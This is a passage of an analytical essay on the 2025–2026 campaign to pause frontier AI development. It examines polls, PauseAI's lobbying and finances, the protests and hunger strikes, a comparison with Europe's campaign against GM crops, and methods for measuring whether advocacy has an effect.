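| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slowly and right first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77% slowly |
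| Fox News, December 2025 | Carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% carefully |

Support for a halt was about twice as high in the Future of Life Institute's survey as in Quinnipiac's, probably mainly because Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead. The institute's campaigning for restrictions and the year between the surveys may also have contributed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found, in September, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The higher figure is still relevant because legislators often have to vote for or against a single bill with no middle option.

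Other poll answers also fit a slowdown better than a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and Gallup found that 79 per cent think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A voter can hold both views and support Amodei's speed limits, but would have to give up the second to support a long American pause that China had not joined.

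Headlines often make public opinion sound more extreme than it is. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported what was apparently the same Politico poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk from AI without being terrified of it.

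Respondents may not be thinking of the same thing. In October 2025, *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 Americans whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and a fifth disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind, and those thinking of their own daily use had given almost the opposite answers to those thinking of society. A poll that mentions "powerful AI systems" avoids some of this confusion, though few respondents will know what separates frontier AI from ordinary AI.

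### Has opinion changed?

Advocates often say that the public is turning against AI, and over several years it probably is. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53 per cent, little changed despite a summer and autumn of alarming news, so the people who joined protest groups in those months may mostly have been worried already.

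Figures from different pollsters cannot show a trend. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in May in which 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's September figure was lower, but the difference does not show that concern fell over the summer. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly 40 per cent expect more harm than good. That is far below Quinnipiac's figure, but the Gallup-Bentley survey also lets people answer that the harm and good are about equal, and many do.

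Support for a pause itself seems fairly steady. After the 2023 open letter, between 51 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on how the question was worded. The most neutral wording produced the lowest figure.

The largest shift in opinion has been a growing divide between liberals and conservatives. The share of liberals who worry that AI might end humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This gives some support to Chen's fear that talk of stopping AI polarises people, though the divide could also reflect a Republican president who champions the technology. A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate, so advocates need conservative support too.

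Almost all of these polls are American. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of research mostly from the United States and Britain, warns against generalising to other countries. There is much less evidence about what people in China would accept.

### From an answer to a vote

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should pause, and the pollster does not mention lower share prices or slower medical research. Opponents would emphasise these drawbacks in a real campaign, and support could fall, as it did before California's 2012 vote on labelling genetically modified food. A September poll found 61 per cent in favour. Food and biotechnology companies then spent about $46 million arguing that labels would raise grocery bills, and in November the measure won only 48.6 per cent. AI companies could easily spend more than that to oppose a pause.

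Most voters also choose between candidates rather than policies, so it matters how many would decide on this issue alone. Suppose 1,000 voters are evenly split between two candidates, only one of whom supports a pause. By AP-NORC's figures, 640 of them think AI is developing too fast and 80 think it is developing too slowly. If 5 per cent of each group would vote on this issue alone, 32 people would vote for the pause candidate and 4 for the opponent. Half of them already support the candidate they agree with, so 16 switch to the pause candidate and 2 switch away. The pause candidate then wins by 514 to 486, a lead of 2.8 points.

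Advocates do not need AI to be most people's main concern, because a minority of voters could decide a close race. But they do need candidates who clearly disagree about AI, and voters who want a pause often have no candidate who supports one. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

A better poll would describe a particular bill, give the best argument on each side, and ask whether people would still support the bill if it made them worse off. It would then ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because of the candidate's position on the bill. The poll would probably show less support, but the result would be much more useful to a legislator.

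### PauseAI's lobbying and money

PauseAI tries to turn vague worry into pressure on particular politicians. In 2026 PauseAI US held a conference, PauseCon, in Washington. Volunteers came from as far away as Alaska for a workshop on lobbying, and De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty of them. The volunteers asked members of Congress to support a treaty halting frontier development, publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction, and back the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill.

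The volunteers also held a rally outside the Capitol, which drew little outside attention. The effect of the meetings is harder to judge, because congressional staff are polite to everyone. PauseAI US could publish a list of the offices its volunteers visited and later record which of those members of Congress had signed a statement or sponsored a bill. The organization hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to 75 during the year, which would make such a record more valuable.

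PauseAI's clearest success in Britain has come from a narrow complaint. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety information it had promised governments it would publish. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office that June, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise. The letter embarrassed the company over something anyone could check, though it did not slow development. It also let politicians take a first step without endorsing a pause.

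PauseAI's finances are weaker than its publicity suggests. The Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder, and before the autumn's surge in support, PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October 2026. New members could make it less dependent on foundations. If 2,000 of them gave £5 a month, it would raise £120,000 a year.

Some critics object to the tone of PauseAI US. Elmore told volunteers at PauseCon that the group practises "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", though the workshop taught them to be courteous to officials. Other critics object that the group supports technical safety work only cautiously. They think alignment research deserves enthusiastic support because AI will probably arrive whether or not there are protests. PauseAI US also refuses to work with AI companies because it fears they would capture it. This protects its independence but makes it harder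 to recruit the AI company employees whose warnings have drawn the most attention to the cause.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI's blockades at OpenAI's entrance did not halt the company's work, but they attracted an unusual amount of attention. In November 2025, an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office walked onto a stage where Altman was speaking and tried to hand him a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial.

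The necessity defence rarely works for protesters. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected it for people who had occupied a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, ruling that it never covers those who break a law other than the one they are protesting against. California's state courts do not have to follow that ruling, but they require defendants to show that they had no adequate legal alternative, and people who can lobby Congress and vote will struggle to show this. Even if activists lose, a trial can give them a chance to make their case to the public.

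Hunger strikers have asked for smaller concessions. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Stop the AI Race now makes a similar demand of every lab. A company could agree without changing much at first, because it would not have to stop until its rivals also agreed, but DeepMind made no such promise during the strike. Callender's recent hunger strike outside Anthropic shows that activists still use the tactic. It is dangerous, though, and there is no good evidence that it has changed a company's plans.

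### The autumn of 2026

The movement's biggest boost came from inside the industry, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a cover story in *Time*, credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Miller of Pause AI UK told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks" and that Coxon had told the world what AI researchers earnestly believe, which is that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

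Tens of thousands of people signed up to Pause AI UK within days, according to Foot. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that the group protested outside Downing Street on 15 September, citing an Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent. The same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. She offered to work with other countries but did not propose a pause.

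Some company leaders had meanwhile begun calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Amodei's proposal was the most detailed. Trump rejected the idea because he feared China would gain an advantage. Democrats in Congress were more receptive. Senator Chris Van Hollen told Common Dreams that "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules, and a week later Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

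A group called Irreplaceable organised the next large action, the Freeze AI walkout of 20 October. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions had launched the group in August, before Coxon resigned. The walkout spread to 50 American cities and campuses, but KQED counted only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

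On 21 November, Pause AI UK marched through London. Anadolu reported hundreds of people, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the number at around 1,000. Even 1,000 would be at most one in twenty of those who had signed up in September, though many of them live far from London. Still, the march was far larger than the group's first protest, which two people attended.

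On 5 December, hundreds more joined the March Against the Machines in London, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026). Several hundred people attended a separate Pause AI Sweden protest in Stockholm that day, according to *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (Techkoll, 2026).

The London march of 5 December was for regulation and more democratic oversight, not a pause. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* makes those demands and complains of stolen copyright, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage, but does not mention superintelligence. Adding the two London crowds together would overstate support for PauseAI's demand.

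### What the campaign against GM crops achieved

European activists against genetically modified (GM) food faced a similar task in the 1990s and largely won. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In 1999 five governments refused to approve any more GM crops. The EU then authorised no new ones for about five years, and European farmers still grow very few.

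Activists did this without huge crowds. For example, they got into the news by occupying an office of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, and some destroyed experimental crops. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because guarding them had become expensive.

Opponents of GM crops were also lucky. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had nothing to do with GM crops, but they frightened people about food and biotechnology just as the first GM crops arrived. AI's opponents have had more relevant events to work with, but their other circumstances are mostly less favourable.

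| | GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events that drew attention | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation |
| Benefit to consumers | Slightly cheaper food at most | Tools that more than a billion people use |
| Commercial pressure | Supermarkets feared losing shoppers | Investors pay for future models, and boycotts are difficult |
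| Friends in power | Green parties in several governments | Some members of Congress, but not the president |
| Effect of a national ban | Kept the crops out of that country's fields | Rivals abroad could carry on |

The last row shows the most important difference. European activists could win one country at a time, since France, for example, did not need China's agreement to keep GM maize out of its fields. But a country that stops training frontier models remains exposed to those built elsewhere. National victories can still help an AI campaign build pressure for a treaty, and the United States has unusual influence because its companies lead in AI and its allies make the chips.

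The GM campaigners also had an easier case to make, since shoppers lost almost nothing by avoiding the new products. Miller tries to make a similar case for AI, saying that people would give up nothing because the campaign only asks companies "not to develop the next generation". Advocates should probably make that point more often, though it leaves out any benefits the next generation could have brought.

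### Which messages work

Campaigners against GM crops accused companies of wrongdoing, while AI protest slogans have often been about probabilities, such as "10% chance of extinction is too high". Historians of social movements tend to think that people mobilise more readily against an injustice and a culprit than against a risk. AI campaigners could draw on existing distrust of AI companies' leaders, in whom 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in Quinnipiac's September poll.

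The message that attracts the most people may lead to a policy other than a pause. When asked what worried them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Someone who fears criminals or greedy executives may be satisfied with passwords, audits and fines. A campaign to stop frontier training has to explain why a well-run company with good intentions could still lose control of its system.

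Experiments could help advocates choose between these messages. The Existential Risk Observatory has found that people who see news coverage of extinction risk from AI become more likely to support a pause. But researchers usually measure such effects within minutes, and many of the effects fade. Al Ramiah's team at AI Safety Camp planned survey experiments on messages about AI in 2026 but does not seem to have published results.

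Such experiments need more people than a volunteer team might expect. If half the public supports a pause and a new message raises that to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 500 in each, they could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more, which is larger than a single message usually achieves. A small team would learn more by testing two messages on enough people than by testing ten on too few. It should also ask the same people again a month later.

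### Do radicals help moderates?

PauseAI expelled the founders of Stop AI because it thought breaking the law would damage the cause. The opposite theory is that radicals make moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using descriptions of invented animal rights and climate groups. People who also read about a faction with radical tactics became more supportive of the moderate faction, because it seemed less radical by comparison. A faction with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

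A study of a real campaign found similar results. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

These findings may not apply well to AI. The effect depends on people seeing a contrast between two groups, and most people could not distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI or Stop the AI Race, whereas Friends of the Earth had been famous for fifty years. Sitting in a road is also different from throwing a firebomb. After the attack on Altman's house, PauseAI had to explain that the suspect was not a member. PauseAI has good reason to keep its distance from Stop AI, and the research suggests that a clear separation would also increase any benefit from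 the comparison.

Disruption carries another risk that climate activists did not face. Few of them had friends at oil companies, but many people who want a slowdown work at AI companies, and the autumn's surge began with one of them. A blockade that stops sympathetic engineers from getting to work could make the next resignation less likely.

### Allies who want something else

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht warned safety advocates against trying to build a mass movement. Leicht feared that opponents would dismiss it as astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign funded by rich donors. Larger interests might also capture it, and a crowd with many grievances might make incoherent demands.

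The accusation of astroturfing became less plausible in autumn 2026, when tens of thousands of people signed up without being paid by a donor. But PauseAI still depends heavily on funding from the Future of Life Institute, whose wealth comes largely from one cryptocurrency entrepreneur's donation in 2021. Opponents will keep mentioning this until members provide more of PauseAI's funding.

Leicht's other two warnings look stronger. The Freeze AI walkout and the March Against the Machines drew people who want cleaner water, secure jobs or payment for artists. Unions have millions of members to PauseAI's thousands, so the unions' priorities are likely to prevail in any alliance. Da Rui and Fournes want a movement to rally behind one simple demand, but that is difficult if the largest groups in it joined for other reasons.

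Opponents of a technology have often won through alliances between people with moral motives and people with commercial ones. Economists call such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them to protect their illegal sales. An AI alliance could work the same way if its members agreed on a particular restriction, even for different reasons.

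Environmental groups are the most natural partners by this test, because a limit on data centres would serve their aims and also restrict training. Unions are a harder case, because a contract that prevents a studio from replacing writers with AI protects jobs without affecting how companies train models. Unions could still support requiring public approval for new frontier models, since this would give their members time to bargain. Groups that campaign against algorithmic discrimination may be the hardest to win over, because some of them see fear of extinction as a distraction that benefits AI companies.

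Advocates can also ask whether an ally would keep campaigning after a partial victory. If AI companies promised to power their data centres with wind and solar energy, some environmental groups would leave the campaign, and PauseAI would have helped make those data centres more acceptable. The allies could reduce that risk by signing a joint demand for a cap on computing power before the campaign begins.

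### Telling advocacy from events

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill two weeks after Coxon resigned, two months after the Hugging Face incident and three years after PauseAI's first protest. Any of these events might have prompted the bill. It is easier to identify what influenced Haigh's speech, because Haigh referred to the people developing AI and not to the protesters at Downing Street.

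The bill's second definition of superintelligence resembles one that Scher and colleagues had published ten months earlier, a clue that existing proposals may have shaped the bill. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that events open a window for new policies and that politicians then choose from existing proposals. On that view, the cyberattacks and the resignation may explain when the bill appeared, and years of drafting may explain some of what it says. The sponsors' emails or a former staff member could show whether the sponsors copied the definition or arrived at it separately.

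Economists have found better ways to separate the effects of a protest from the effects of whatever caused it. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the conservative Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain, which was unrelated to local politics, kept people at home in some places. Where it stayed dry, more people protested, Republicans did better in the next year's elections, and members of Congress later voted more conservatively. The rallies themselves must therefore have had some effect. Researchers could use the same method on a nationwide AI protest, but two dozen people in a city are too few to have a measurable effect.

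Lobbying is easier to test because campaigners can choose at random whom to approach first. In 2006, the political scientist Daniel Bergan ran an experiment in New Hampshire in which supporters of a workplace smoking ban emailed a random selection of legislators. Bergan estimated that the emails made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the ban, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger. PauseAI US could run a similar test by listing 90 suitable congressional districts and starting new local groups in a random half of them this year and in the rest a year later. Before starting the second set, it would count how many representatives in each half had backed a treaty. News about rogue agents would reach both halves equally, so any large difference between them would be due to the groups.
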